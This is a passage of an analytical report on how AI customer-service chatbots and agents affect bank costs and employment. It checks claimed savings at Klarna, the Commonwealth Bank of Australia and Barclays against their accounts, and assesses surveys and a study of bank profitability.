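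Small teams often save less, because they need spare staff to keep queues short and cannot employ a fraction of a person on a shift. Suppose a team receives 60 calls an hour, each lasting ten minutes, and wants to answer 80% of them within 20 seconds. It needs 14 people, according to the standard queueing formula for call centres. At nine minutes per call it needs 13, so a 10% cut in handling time reduces the team by 7%.

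Staff turnover affects the result because a centre that constantly hires has more newcomers, who gain most from these tools. If new staff save 131 seconds per call and others save 41, as the pension manager's estimates suggest, a centre where 45% of staff are new would save an average of about 82 seconds per call, and one where 10% are new would save 50.

High turnover also lets an employer reduce its payroll without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre staff leave each year, and that each departure costs a US employer $10,000 to $20,000. At that rate, a centre with 100 staff loses about five people a month and could cut seven jobs in roughly six weeks by not replacing those who leave.

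The tool may also reduce staff turnover. Among the software company's staff with less than six months' experience, the share who left was about 10 percentage points lower with the tool, compared with a usual rate of 25%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on productivity, because managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

In a hypothetical centre with 100 staff who cost $40,000 each, freeing 7% of their time is worth up to $280,000 a year. If 60 people leave each year, half of them in their first six months, and the tool prevents 40% of those early departures, the centre replaces 12 fewer people. At $15,000 per replacement, that saves $180,000. If the tool costs $120,000 a year, the centre gains $340,000 if it can cut its payroll by the full 7%, but only $60,000 if the freed time goes unused. Over time, lower turnover also reduces the time saved, because the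 tool has fewer newcomers to help.

Introducing the tool takes staff time too. Staff at the software company attended a three-hour session, which would cost this centre about $6,000 in wages. The pension manager's trainers told interviewers that the software worked poorly at first and added to their workload. Barr described a similar early dip in productivity in manufacturing.

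## Checking the savings when AI replaces service staff

A company that lets AI answer customers by itself can save much more than one that only gives its staff better tools, because conversations the AI completes need no employee. The saving is also easier to overstate, because a customer who stops typing to a chatbot may be satisfied or may have given up, whereas an employee usually knows whether she has solved the problem.

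### Cost per resolved issue

Suppose a bank pays $6 each time an employee deals with a customer's problem. It installs an AI that takes every contact first, at $0.50 each, and resolves 60% of them. The other 40% go to an employee.

- average cost = AI cost + share passed to staff × cost of a human contact
- $0.50 + 40% × $6 = $2.90

The bank appears to have cut its costs by 52%, but employees now handle only the contacts the AI could not. If these take 50% longer than the old average, each costs $9, and the average cost across all contacts becomes $4.10.

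This can happen without any employee working more slowly. Suppose that before automation, 60% of problems were easy and cost $4 each, while the other 40% were hard and cost $9 each, for an average of $6. Automating the easy ones removes 60% of the bank's human contacts but only 40% of their cost.

The number of contacts may also change. If it rises by 30%, the bank pays 1.3 × $4.10, or $5.33, for each problem it used to solve for $6, which is a saving of 11% before the cost of installing the system. With that increase, the bank would spend more than before if the AI resolved less than about 54% of contacts.

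Every extra contact costs the bank money, but whether it improves service depends on why the customer got in touch. Service improves when a customer gets a useful answer at midnight to a question she would never have waited on hold to ask, but not when she comes back with the same problem because the first attempt didn't help.

Companies often judge chatbots by their containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person. If 100 customers contact a bank and the AI solves 60 of their problems, employees solve 25, and 15 customers give up without reaching an employee, the containment rate is 75%, although the AI resolved only 60% of the problems.

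Those 15 customers make the bank's figures look better. The bank spent $275, but it would have spent $410 if all 40 unresolved cases had reached an employee. It can therefore cut costs by making its staff harder to find. Even the cost per resolved issue falls, from $4.10 to $3.24, because the bank left 15 expensive problems unsolved. The cost per resolved issue is therefore useful only alongside the share of problems solved, which fell from 100% to 85%.

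To measure how often problems are resolved, a bank can check whether the same customer contacts it again about the same problem by chat, phone or email. It also needs to ask a sample of customers whether their problem was solved, because someone who gives up and closes her account will never contact the bank again.

Replacing staff with AI can waste customer time worth more than the bank saves. Suppose a customer used to spend 10 minutes waiting for and talking to an employee. Now everyone spends 3 minutes with the AI, and 40% then spend another 20 minutes reaching an employee and explaining the problem again. The average is 11 minutes per contact, or 14.3 minutes per original problem once contacts rise by 30%. At $20 an hour, the extra 4.3 minutes are worth $1.43, more than twice the bank's saving of $0.67. An AI that answers immediately and correctly would instead save customers time, but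 that benefit would not appear in the bank's accounts.

### What Klarna said it saved

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, has made some of the most widely reported claims about AI in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. The chatbot handled two thirds of customer service chats, and the company expected it to improve its results by $40 million (Fortune, 2024).

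In November 2025, Klarna told investors that its AI assistant did the work of 853 agents, solved 81% of customer service chats and saved $58 million a year. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said on an earnings call that the saving was $60 million.

According to a footnote in the presentation, Klarna based the estimate on a reduction in monthly "errands" (service requests) and the cost of handling those requests by human chat. The estimate covers the human work that Klarna avoided, and the footnote mentions no deduction for the AI supplier's fees or for the engineers who maintain the assistant.

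The saving works out to about $68,000 for each of the 853 agents, which is high for work that companies often outsource to countries with lower wages. At $40,000 per agent, as in the previous section's hypothetical call centre, the saving would be $34 million.

Klarna also reported 28 million conversations a year. If the assistant handled them all, it saved about $2 per conversation, and each of the 853 agents would have had to handle about 150 every working day. An agent could do that only if most conversations were very short or she handled several at once. Many were therefore probably quick questions, and some customers might have found the answer in the app without the chatbot. Counting every such conversation as a human chat avoided would overstate the saving.

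Klarna's figures on speed suggest that customers gained as well. According to CX Dive (2025), a customer service trade publication, a Klarna spokesperson said the company was responding 82% faster and the average problem now took less than two minutes to solve. If both figures measure resolution time, customers used to need about 11 minutes. If a customer's time is worth $20 an hour, saving nine minutes is worth $3, more than the $2 that Klarna saved. The spokesperson also reported a 25% drop in repeat issues, which is better evidence of resolution than a containment rate.

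The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is, because it gets easier questions. Julie Geller of Info-Tech Research Group told CX Dive that Klarna's AI takes the simple, frequent requests. Klarna's claim that customers are as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents has the same weakness. Suppose customers rate human help 9 out of 10 on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. If the AI takes all the easy problems and scores 7, Klarna could accurately report equal satisfaction, even though ratings for help with easy problems fell from 9 to 7. A fair test would randomly assign similar requests to the AI or to an employee.

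### The return to human agents

In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting customer service workers again, and Siemiatkowski said that customers should always be able to speak to a person. He called the new workforce an "Uber type" arrangement. He also told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and ended up with lower quality.

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that Klarna had "overpivoted to cost containment". She said customers had complained of generic answers and that the AI could not handle more complicated questions. She also thought Klarna had laid off people whose knowledge of the company it needed.

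Klarna denied that it had reversed its strategy, and its figures mostly support the denial. Its AI assistant was still handling two thirds of inquiries in May 2025, and by September Klarna said the assistant was solving 81% of chats. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a chatbot can handle a chat without solving the problem, but they don't suggest that Klarna was moving work back from AI to people. Klarna changed its approach to the remaining cases and how easily customers could reach a person.

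Klarna's decision to hire people for "empathy, expertise, and real conversations", as its spokesperson put it, still weakens the original claim. The company would have had little reason to hire them if the first version of the service had been as good as the one it replaced. Part of the early saving may therefore have come from providing worse service.

### Klarna's accounts

The spending that Klarna reports as "customer service and operations" fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to Fintech Takes (2025), a newsletter that examined the documents for Klarna's stock market listing. Klarna launched its AI assistant in February 2024, so $47 million of the $84 million fall came before the launch. Klarna had also laid off about a tenth of its employees in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

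Klarna prefers to report customer service cost per transaction, which fell from $0.32 in the first quarter of 2023 to $0.19 in the first quarter of 2025. But service costs were already falling relative to purchases before the AI assistant arrived. Dividing them by the yearly purchase volumes in Klarna's November 2025 presentation gives a cost per $100 of purchases of about $0.35 in 2022, $0.26 in 2023 and $0.19 in 2024. That is a fall of about a quarter in 2023, without the assistant, and a similar fall in 2024.

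Spending then began to rise, reaching $155 million in the first nine months of 2025, up from $148 million a year earlier, according to Klarna's interim accounts. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports $57 million for the quarter, after adjustments that mainly exclude share-based pay. The table compares this with the same quarter in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figures come from Klarna's *Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) and exclude a business that Klarna later sold.

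| Second quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted customer service and operations cost | $47m | $48m | $57m |
| Active consumers | 85m | 111m | 120m |
| Purchase volume | $25.0bn | $31.2bn | $36.6bn |
| Revenue | $661m | $823m | $1,042m |
| Cost per active consumer | $0.55 | $0.43 | $0.48 |
| Cost per $100 of purchases | $0.188 | $0.154 | $0.156 |
| Cost per $100 of revenue | $7.11 | $5.83 | $5.47 |

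Between 2024 and 2025, Klarna's service costs per consumer, per dollar of purchases and per dollar of revenue all fell by about a fifth. Between 2025 and 2026, the cost per consumer rose by 10%, the cost per dollar of purchases rose by 1%, and the cost per dollar of revenue fell by 6%. An analyst could use the same accounts to argue that the service had become more expensive, stayed about the same or become cheaper, depending on the measure.

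Klarna counts as a consumer anyone who bought something, made a payment or logged into its app in the past year. In the year to June 2025 it added 26 million consumers, helped by people who came from Stocard, an app for storing loyalty cards. Someone who only opens an app to show a loyalty card rarely needs help with a payment, so the fall in cost per consumer that year overstates the efficiency gain. By 2026 customers were using Klarna more heavily, and its payment card had five times as many active users as a year earlier. Heavier use would tend to raise the number of questions per person.

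**Purchases** are closer to the source of the work, since a purchase can lead to a return, a dispute or a late payment. The 1% rise in the cost per dollar of purchases is too small to mean much, because Klarna rounds its costs to the nearest million dollars. After removing the effect of exchange rates, the cost fell by about 0.5%. If pay in shares is included, it fell by 3%.

Revenue can grow for reasons that have nothing to do with service. In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna's revenue included a $69 million gain from selling loans to investors, with no such gain a year earlier. Without it, the cost per $100 of revenue would have been $5.86, almost the same as in 2025. Removing the whole gain slightly overcorrects, because Klarna gave up future interest when it sold the loans, but it shows how much the ratio depends on decisions made outside the call centre.

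None of these ratios measures the cost of resolving a problem. Purchase volume is the best of the three, and it suggests a large improvement up to mid-2025 and then almost no change for a year.

### Can a company save money while its bill rises?

Klarna's claimed saving could be real even though its bill rose. The saving is measured against what it would have cost for people to answer the same requests, and Klarna had many more customers in 2026 than in 2024. Customer service and operations cost about $210 million in the year to September 2025. If the assistant saved $58 million, the bill would have been about $268 million without it, so the saving was about 22%.

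The accounts also don't confirm the saving. If costs had grown in line with purchases after the second quarter of 2025, they would have reached about $56 million a year later, close to what Klarna spent. The assistant may have kept saving as much per purchase as before, but this line shows no sign that it saved more, even though AI models improved greatly over that year.

The estimated savings also depend on what Klarna would have done without the assistant. Instead of hiring 853 people, it could have improved its app, written clearer payment reminders or used a simpler chatbot. Compared with the best of those alternatives, the assistant would have saved less than $58 million.

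Klarna also reports customer service and operations as a single cost line, so growth in operational work could hide a fall in service costs. Some of the assistant's cost may fall under technology and product development, where Klarna's adjusted spending rose from $93 million to $111 million between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Its results do not show how much of that went to the assistant. If Klarna moved work from service staff to engineers, the service line alone would exaggerate the saving.

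Klarna's company-wide figures can also mislead. Klarna (2026) reported in February that its number of employees had fallen by 49% since 2022 while revenue had grown by 104%. But average pay rose as the workforce shrank, so staff costs fell by much less. In its November 2025 presentation, Klarna reported a 47% drop in employees, from 5,527 to 2,907, but only a 15% drop in total staff costs, from $696 million to $591 million. Employee counts also leave out work given to outside contractors.

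The next year may be more informative. Klarna (2026) reported that purchase volume grew by only 10% in the third quarter, to $36.1 billion, and active consumers by 7%, to 122 million. Service and operations costs had grown by 18% in the second quarter. If they kept growing at that rate, they would be rising relative to purchase volume, and Klarna would have to show that its customers were getting better service or bringing harder problems.

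### The Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced incoming calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that call volumes were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. In August the bank apologised and reversed the decision. It admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It let the affected employees choose whether to stay.

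Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week looks too small to account for 45 jobs. The pension manager's staff in the previous section each took about 22 calls a day, or 110 a week, so at that rate about 18 people could handle 2,000 calls. Bank calls may take longer, but they would have to take about two and a half times as long to occupy 45 people.

The bank and the union could also both have been right about the calls. Suppose the bank would have received 40,000 calls in a week without the bot, and the bot handles 2,000 of them. Employees now answer 38,000. If they answered 36,000 a week before the bot arrived, the bank needs more staff than it did then, even though the bot has saved them work. Klarna's claim of a saving alongside a growing bill follows the same pattern. A manager who assumes that such a saving leaves employees to spare will cut people who are still needed.

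The bank has since made other job cuts, but these don't show that the voice bot became able to do the work of those 45 people. A bank can also cut jobs after moving work abroad, closing a product or reorganising a department. Evidence on the bot would have to include how many calls it resolved, how long other callers waited and how much overtime employees worked.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

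Cash machines are a common example of automation that left employment almost intact. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen reported that the average urban bank branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, a fall of 35%. But branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Together, these changes imply that teller jobs fell by only 7%. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time advising customers and selling products.

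This is an example of Acemoglu and Restrepo's productivity effect. But over the same years, the United States also removed legal limits on where banks could open branches, so some of the new branches would have opened without cash machines. The number of teller jobs is therefore weak evidence of what the machines alone did.

The number of teller jobs eventually fell too, from about 600,000 in 2008 to about 350,000 in 2023, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The cash machine had taken over one of a teller's tasks, but customers still came to the branch for the others. When they started to pay bills and deposit cheques on their phones, they lost much of their reason to visit, and banks closed branches.

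An AI agent could have either effect. If it handles only simple questions, a company might spend part of the saving on more or better human help, as Klarna says it wants to do. But the expansion that protected tellers' jobs is less likely in a call centre. New branches brought in deposits and borrowers, so banks had a reason to open more when branches became cheaper to run. Banks have little reason to want more phone calls when calls become cheaper to handle, and few customers have problems they would report only if the service cost less to run.

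The number of service jobs therefore depends mostly on how many hard cases remain and how much help the bank chooses to offer. In the example at the start of this section, hard cases made up 40% of contacts but took 60% of employees' paid time. If the AI handled all the easy cases and nothing else changed, the bank would still need 60% of its staff. A better model that also resolved half of the hard cases would cut that to 30%.

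### When a chatbot fails a bank customer

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated in *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) that 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Customers had complained to the agency about wrong information, chatbots that did not understand their problem, and loops of unhelpful answers with no way to reach an employee.

Some of these failures cost customers money. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a payment date may owe a late fee. If the chatbot does not recognise that a customer is disputing a card payment, the customer may miss the deadline and lose legal protection. People who are under stress or writing in a second language are more likely to phrase a request in a way the software misinterprets.

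The complaints show that these harms happen, but not how often. Few people complain to a regulator, and the CFPB did not compare chatbots with employees, who also make mistakes. Most of the evidence also predates current models, which interpret ordinary language much better than the keyword-based chatbots that many banks used in 2022. But even a chatbot that interprets a complaint correctly can't refund a fee unless the bank has authorized it to.

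Banks can be liable for what their software tells people. In the best-known ruling, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements. When calculating its savings from AI, a bank should subtract such compensation, any fees it has to refund and the cost of handling complaints.

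### Legal duties to offer a person

The clearest rule for finance is the European Union's 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance, which applies from June 2026. When a company uses online tools such as chatbots or robo-advisers to explain a contract, a consumer can ask for a person before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. The right concerns explanations of the contract, so it does not cover every question about a lost card or a late payment.

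When a company makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means, such as refusing a loan, European data protection law generally gives that person a separate right to ask for human review. This right doesn't apply to an ordinary chat about an account balance, which involves no such decision.

Britain's rule is less specific. The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires financial firms to provide support that meets their customers' needs and to pay particular attention to vulnerable people. A bank can use AI under this rule, but it must be able to show that customers get good results, which for some will mean access to an employee.

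In the United States, the CFPB announced in 2024 that it planned a rule against automated systems that trap customers. It had not issued the rule when the administration changed in January 2025. Existing law still requires banks to investigate certain errors and disputes, whether the customer reports them to a person or a machine.

If a bank is required to offer customers a person, the number of contacts that reach staff depends on customers' choices as well as the AI's abilities. Suppose a quarter of the customers whose easy problems the AI could have solved ask for an employee instead. In the opening example, that adds 15 easy contacts per 100 for staff to handle, at $4 each, and raises the average cost from $4.10 to $4.70. If total contacts are still 30% higher than before, the bank pays $6.11 per original problem, slightly more than the $6 it paid without AI.

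Contacts would probably increase less in that case, since fewer customers would have to come back after a failed chat. If contacts returned to their original number, the bank would pay $4.70 and save 22%. Whether the duty removes the saving therefore depends largely on how many repeat contacts came from people who wanted an employee in the first place.

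## Following the savings into bank accounts and payrolls

A call centre is only one department of a bank, so even a large saving there may barely change the bank's total costs. Suppose AI saves 30% of the time employees spend on tasks that fill 20% of all staff hours, and pay makes up half of the bank's expenses. If pay fell in proportion to the hours saved, total costs would fall by 3%.

- largest possible saving = time saved on the tasks × their share of staff hours × pay's share of expenses
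- 30% × 20% × 50% = 3%

A bank saves the full 3% only if it cuts every freed hour from its payroll and pays nothing for the software. The table traces the saving for a hypothetical bank with 50,000 employees who cost $100,000 each.

| | Per year | Share of expenses |
|---|---|---|
| All expenses | $10bn | 100% |
| Pay | $5bn | 50% |
| Pay for time spent on the affected tasks | $1bn | 10% |
| Value of the time saved | $300m | 3% |
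| Payroll cut, if half of that time leads to fewer jobs | $150m | 1.5% |
| Left after $60m for software and for checking its work | $90m | 0.9% |

The payroll cut equals 1,500 jobs. If the bank dismisses those employees and pays each of them half a year's salary, severance costs $75 million and leaves a saving of only $15 million in the first year. The saving is also smaller if the affected staff earn less than average, as clerical workers often do. If they earn half the average, the largest possible saving falls from 3% of expenses to 1.5%.

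Ordinary changes in a bank's finances easily hide amounts like these. A 2% pay rise would cost this bank about $100 million, more than the $90 million it saves. If its income is $16 billion, the saving lowers its cost-to-income ratio from 62.5% to 61.9%. A 1% rise in income would lower the ratio by about the same amount.

### What 73 US banks expect

Banks themselves expect larger savings. The investment bank D.A. Davidson surveyed 73 US banks, which on average expected AI to cut expenses by 4.5% to 5% and raise revenue by 2.5% to 3% over two to three years, according to S&P Global (2026). Banks with more than $50 billion in assets expected expenses to fall by 5.6% and revenue to rise by 3.1%.

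If pay makes up half of expenses and the whole reduction comes from staff, payrolls would have to shrink by 9% to 10%. If AI saves 30% of the time spent on the tasks it helps with, those tasks would have to fill nearly a third of all staff hours, and the bank would have to remove every freed hour from its payroll. Banks could also save on other costs, such as outside contractors, but they will have to pay for the software.

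S&P Global describes the expected expense benefit as about twice the revenue benefit, which is roughly true in percentage terms. The gap is much smaller in dollars, because a bank's revenue is larger than its expenses. For every $100 of revenue, a bank with a cost-to-income ratio of 60% would save about $2.85 and take in an extra $2.75. Its profit before loan losses and tax would rise by 14%, from $40 to $45.60. But banks can't all raise their revenue by winning customers from one another, so some of the 73 will probably gain less than they expect.

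Only 11% of the banks, or about eight, said they could measure their cost savings. Even among the 35% that said they already had quantifiable uses of AI in operation, most could not measure what they had saved. A bank knows what it pays for software licences, but to calculate the saving it also needs to know how many hours the work would have taken without the software. Few banks record how long employees spend on each task.

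Expenses may not fall even where AI saves time. D.A. Davidson's analysts concluded from talks with bank managers that many expect to spend the savings on staff who bring in revenue. If a bank saves $100 million in its back office and spends it on hiring 500 lenders and advisers, its expenses stay the same, its headcount may barely change, and any benefit appears as revenue. An analyst could then credit AI with income that the new employees earned, although the bank might have hired them anyway.

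### Gains that executives perceive and gains in revenue

A larger survey covered results as well as expectations. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues from Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond surveyed nearly 750 US finance chiefs and other senior financial executives from all industries between November 2025 and January 2026.

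Executives estimated how much AI had raised their company's output per worker. They also estimated its effect on revenue and on the number of employees, from which Baslandze and colleagues calculated a stricter measure:

- implied productivity gain = % change in revenue due to AI − % change in employees due to AI

| | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain that executives perceived, all industries | 1.8% | 3.0% |
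| Implied gain, all industries | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Implied gain, finance | 0.8% | Over 2% |

The perceived gain for 2025 was three times the implied one. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue takes time to catch up, noting that in each sector the perceived gain for 2025 was about as large as the implied gain for 2026. This is weak support, because the 2026 figures were forecasts by the same executives. Some of the saved time, such as the 22 minutes a day that faster calls freed at the pension manager, may never lead to extra revenue or a smaller payroll. Executives may also overrate tools they chose to buy.

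The implied gains came mainly from companies that wanted to sell more. Among companies that had invested in AI, the implied gain in 2025 was 0.8 percentage points higher for those that considered new or better products a very important reason for investing than for those that did not. The difference was the same for companies that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Companies that wanted to reduce labour costs gained 0.2 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

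These are correlations, and the formula favours companies that seek revenue. Using AI to win customers raises a company's implied productivity, but spending less on contractors or office space does not. Higher prices also raise it, as Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge, and so do customers won from a rival, although the rival loses the same revenue. The link with reaching customers also weakened when the researchers gave larger companies more weight, so it may have little relevance to big banks.

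Finance may depend more on job cuts for its productivity gains from AI than other industries do. Its executives expected AI to reduce employment by 1.2% in 2026, the largest fall among the four sectors surveyed. That is about 111,000 US jobs, with a margin of error from 74,000 to 148,000. The productivity formula subtracts the change in employment, so a 1.2% fall would account for about half of the implied gain of just over 2%. This share is approximate because only the employment figure gives more weight to large companies.

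The expected job losses also make the forecasts in the D.A. Davidson survey look optimistic. If employment fell by 1.2% a year for three years and pay made up half of expenses, banks would save about 1.8% of their expenses, well short of 4.5%. Unless banks are planning deeper job cuts than insurers and other financial companies, the rest of the savings would have to come from something other than staff.

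### Did generative AI make banks less profitable?

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) uses US banks' financial accounts to estimate that adopting generative AI reduced their return on equity (yearly profit as a percentage of shareholders' money) by 4.28 percentage points and their return on assets by 0.46 points. These returns averaged 10.8% and 1.2% in the data, so the typical adopter would have lost about two fifths of its profit. Kikuchi attributes the fall to the cost of specialists, computing and installation, and expects profits to recover later.

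The abstract mentions 809 financial institutions, but the synthetic difference-in-differences estimate compares only ten adopters with 36 other banks. With so few adopters, a 21-point fall in return on equity at each of two banks would account for the whole result.

Kikuchi classifies a bank as an adopter if its filings with the US securities regulator contain any of a list of keywords. The list includes "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but also "digital transformation", "automated underwriting" and "robo-advisor", terms that banks used long before generative AI. This method would count a bank that only warned investors about competitors' use of AI, and miss one that gave all its staff a chatbot but never mentioned it in its filings. Kikuchi reports similar results after excluding standard risk warnings, but that does not identify the banks that use AI without mentioning it.

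Kikuchi treats ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a natural experiment because OpenAI's reasons for releasing it were unrelated to banks' profits. But every bank could use ChatGPT from the same day, so only the choice to write about AI separates the adopters from the other banks. Banks under pressure to cut costs may have been keener to write about it.

The timing is also a problem because the study counts adoption from the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and many US banks had to pay more to keep their depositors. If the ten adopters relied more on nervous depositors or held more bonds that had lost value, their profits would have fallen anyway. Matching banks on their earlier profits cannot remove the effect of a later crisis that hits them differently.

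Kikuchi's own quarter-by-quarter results raise further doubts. The method requires adopters and their comparison group to have similar returns before adoption, but the adopters' returns were already falling behind. Their return on assets then rose from about 0.1 points below the comparison group in the quarter before adoption to 0.3 points above it in the quarter of adoption, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 0.46 points afterwards. Kikuchi suggests that banks spent heavily on preparations before they first mentioned AI, but in that case the first mention does not mark the date of adoption.

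The size of the loss is also implausible. The median bank in the data had assets of $5.8 billion, so a fall of 0.46 percentage points in its return on assets would cost it about $27 million a year. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median company with at least 500 employees expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026. Some banks spend far more, but a mid-sized bank is very unlikely to have spent $27 million on generative AI in 2023.

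Kikuchi also finds that banks had a return on equity 0.42 points higher when their filings mentioned AI, and attributes this to better banks adopting AI first. That calculation uses 24,270 quarterly observations, but the study's data summary lists returns for only 13,777, so it seems to rely on many estimated or filled-in values.

Even a sound estimate of this kind would measure profit rather than productivity. Suppose a bank with $1 billion of equity earns $100 million, a return of 10%. If it expects a recession and sets aside an extra $40 million for bad loans, its return drops to 6%, ignoring tax. That fall is about as large as the one Kikuchi reports, yet the bank's employees handle as many loans per hour as before. Return on equity also rises when a bank buys back shares, because the purchase reduces its equity.

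Accounting rules can make a worthwhile project look bad at first. If a bank spends $50 million on training staff and reorganising data that it will use for ten years, it usually has to subtract most of that from profit straight away. A temporary loss is therefore believable, but to measure it, researchers would need to know when each bank gave AI to each department and how many hours the department's work took before and after.

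### Barclays' £1.1 billion

Barclays announced in October 2026 that it was cutting about 5,000 jobs that year, or 5% of its workforce, and expected more than £1.1 billion of gross efficiency savings in 2027 (Mawson, 2026, *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*). Gross savings are the total saved by individual projects, before subtracting pay rises, inflation and new spending.

Barclays forecast that its total costs would fall by much less, from about £18.5 billion in 2026 to £18.4 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026). The gross savings equal 6% of costs, while the forecast fall is about 0.5%, so higher costs elsewhere will offset roughly £1 billion of the savings.

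Even the small net fall may come from the end of one-off charges. Barclays spent £201 million on what it calls structural cost actions in the third quarter of 2026 and planned to spend about £300 million more in the fourth. If the £18.5 billion includes these charges and 2027 has none, the bank's other costs will rise about 2%, from £18.0 billion to £18.4 billion.

The gross savings could still be real, since Barclays might have spent £19.5 billion in 2027 without them. But the bank also wants the savings to fund investment. If it would not have made those investments without the programme, it would otherwise have spent less than £19.5 billion, and the programme will have cut spending by less than £1.1 billion. Shareholders might prefer the new investments to lower costs, but they should judge those investments by the income they produce.

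Job cuts probably explain only part of the £1.1 billion, which works out to £220,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs. If the average job costs Barclays £80,000 a year including pensions and taxes, removing 5,000 would save £400 million. The other £700 million would have to come from sources such as buildings, suppliers and old computer systems.

Barclays now expects its 2026 operating expenses to be £1.5 billion higher than the roughly £17 billion in its earlier guidance, as listed by the investment research company Zacks. The two figures may not cover exactly the same costs or businesses, but a bank can deliver all the savings it promised and still spend more than it once planned.

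Barclays' cost-to-income ratio improved from 63% to 62% in the year to the third quarter, while income rose by 3%. On those rounded figures, costs grew by about 1%, so the ratio improved only because income grew faster. Some of the income growth had little to do with efficiency. Income from trading shares rose by 47% because clients traded more (Ingham, 2026, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI*), which more than offset a 19% fall in income from trading bonds, currencies and commodities.

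### How much of the job cutting is due to AI?

Barclays' chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, said that AI was "the icing on the cake, not the cake". The bank is also standardising its data, replacing old systems and simplifying its procedures. About 60% of its restructuring actions concern support functions. Finance director Anna Cross said the bank needs fewer software developers there because AI makes them more productive. EconoTimes notes that the 60% refers to actions, which can differ greatly in how many jobs they remove, whereas *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports it as a share of the job cuts.

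Cross also said that better technology for customers had cut call-centre volumes by 10% in a year, and that changes to branch staffing had cut employees per branch by about 10%. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, because an ordinary banking app can reduce calls about balances, and shorter opening hours can reduce the staff each branch needs.

Barclays was cutting jobs before it used generative AI widely. It cut 5,000 in 2023 and set a £2 billion savings plan in early 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The 2026 cuts are about the same size, so they may continue that programme, with AI now enabling some of the cuts that older software and reorganisation once did. Carsten Maple of the University of Warwick told Cameron that the announcement showed AI beginning to influence employment in banking, but that it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI. The union Unite called the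 technology an "excuse".

British banks had a legal reason to cut jobs before the end of 2026. From January 2027, a court can award unlimited compensation for unfair dismissal; the previous maximum was about £124,000. Butcher writes in *Morning Coffee*, a column on a financial careers website, that lawyers told Reuters in December 2026 that job cuts in financial services had increased sharply ahead of the change. The lawyers also said that some employers were moving jobs to countries where dismissal is easier. A wave of cuts in late 2026 is therefore poor evidence that AI had just become good enough to replace people.

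Other large banks have linked job cuts to technology as well.

| Bank | Announcement or report in 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | About 5,000 jobs | During 2026 |
| Standard Chartered | More than 7,000 corporate-function jobs | By 2030 |
| HSBC | Possibly 20,000 jobs | Over several years |
| National Australia Bank | 2,500 jobs | Mostly before Christmas 2026 |

These figures are not equally firm. Standard Chartered set out a plan in May, while HSBC's figure comes from a March Bloomberg report on how many jobs an AI-driven restructuring could remove. National Australia Bank made its cuts amid "rapid technological change", according to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026), but that phrase covers much more than AI. Adding them up would mix jobs that have gone with jobs that may disappear by the end of the decade.

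### Why so few bankers report job losses

*Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* (2026) reports a survey of 206 bank executives by the trade publication American Banker. Only 3% said AI had led to workforce reductions at their bank, while 28% said it was making work more efficient. But a third of executives at large national banks expected significant reductions within 12 months, as did 30% at midsize and regional banks.

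The 3% figure is consistent with the announcements because American Banker published the survey in the spring, before Standard Chartered, Barclays and National Australia Bank announced their cuts. The survey also counted executives rather than jobs, so it gave a manager at a bank with 200 employees the same weight as one at a bank with 200,000. Cuts at only the largest 3% of banks could still affect a large share of the industry's employees.

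Executives have overestimated AI job losses before. Mawson reports that in a 2025 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents across industries expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. A year later, 14% said it had done so, and 39% expected reductions in the year ahead. If bankers are as far off as those respondents were, about one in seven large national banks will make significant cuts within the year, rather than one in three. But models have improved quickly since those forecasts, so later forecasts may be more accurate.

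Companies also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Investors may prefer cuts that seem to come from new technology to cuts that come from weak profits. Bradley Leimer, a consultant, told American Banker that some companies had blamed AI for cuts that were actually caused by overhiring or poor management. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 120,136 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first nine months of 2026, about 21% of all the cuts they announced. This count relies on the employers' own explanations and includes planned cuts that may take years to carry out.

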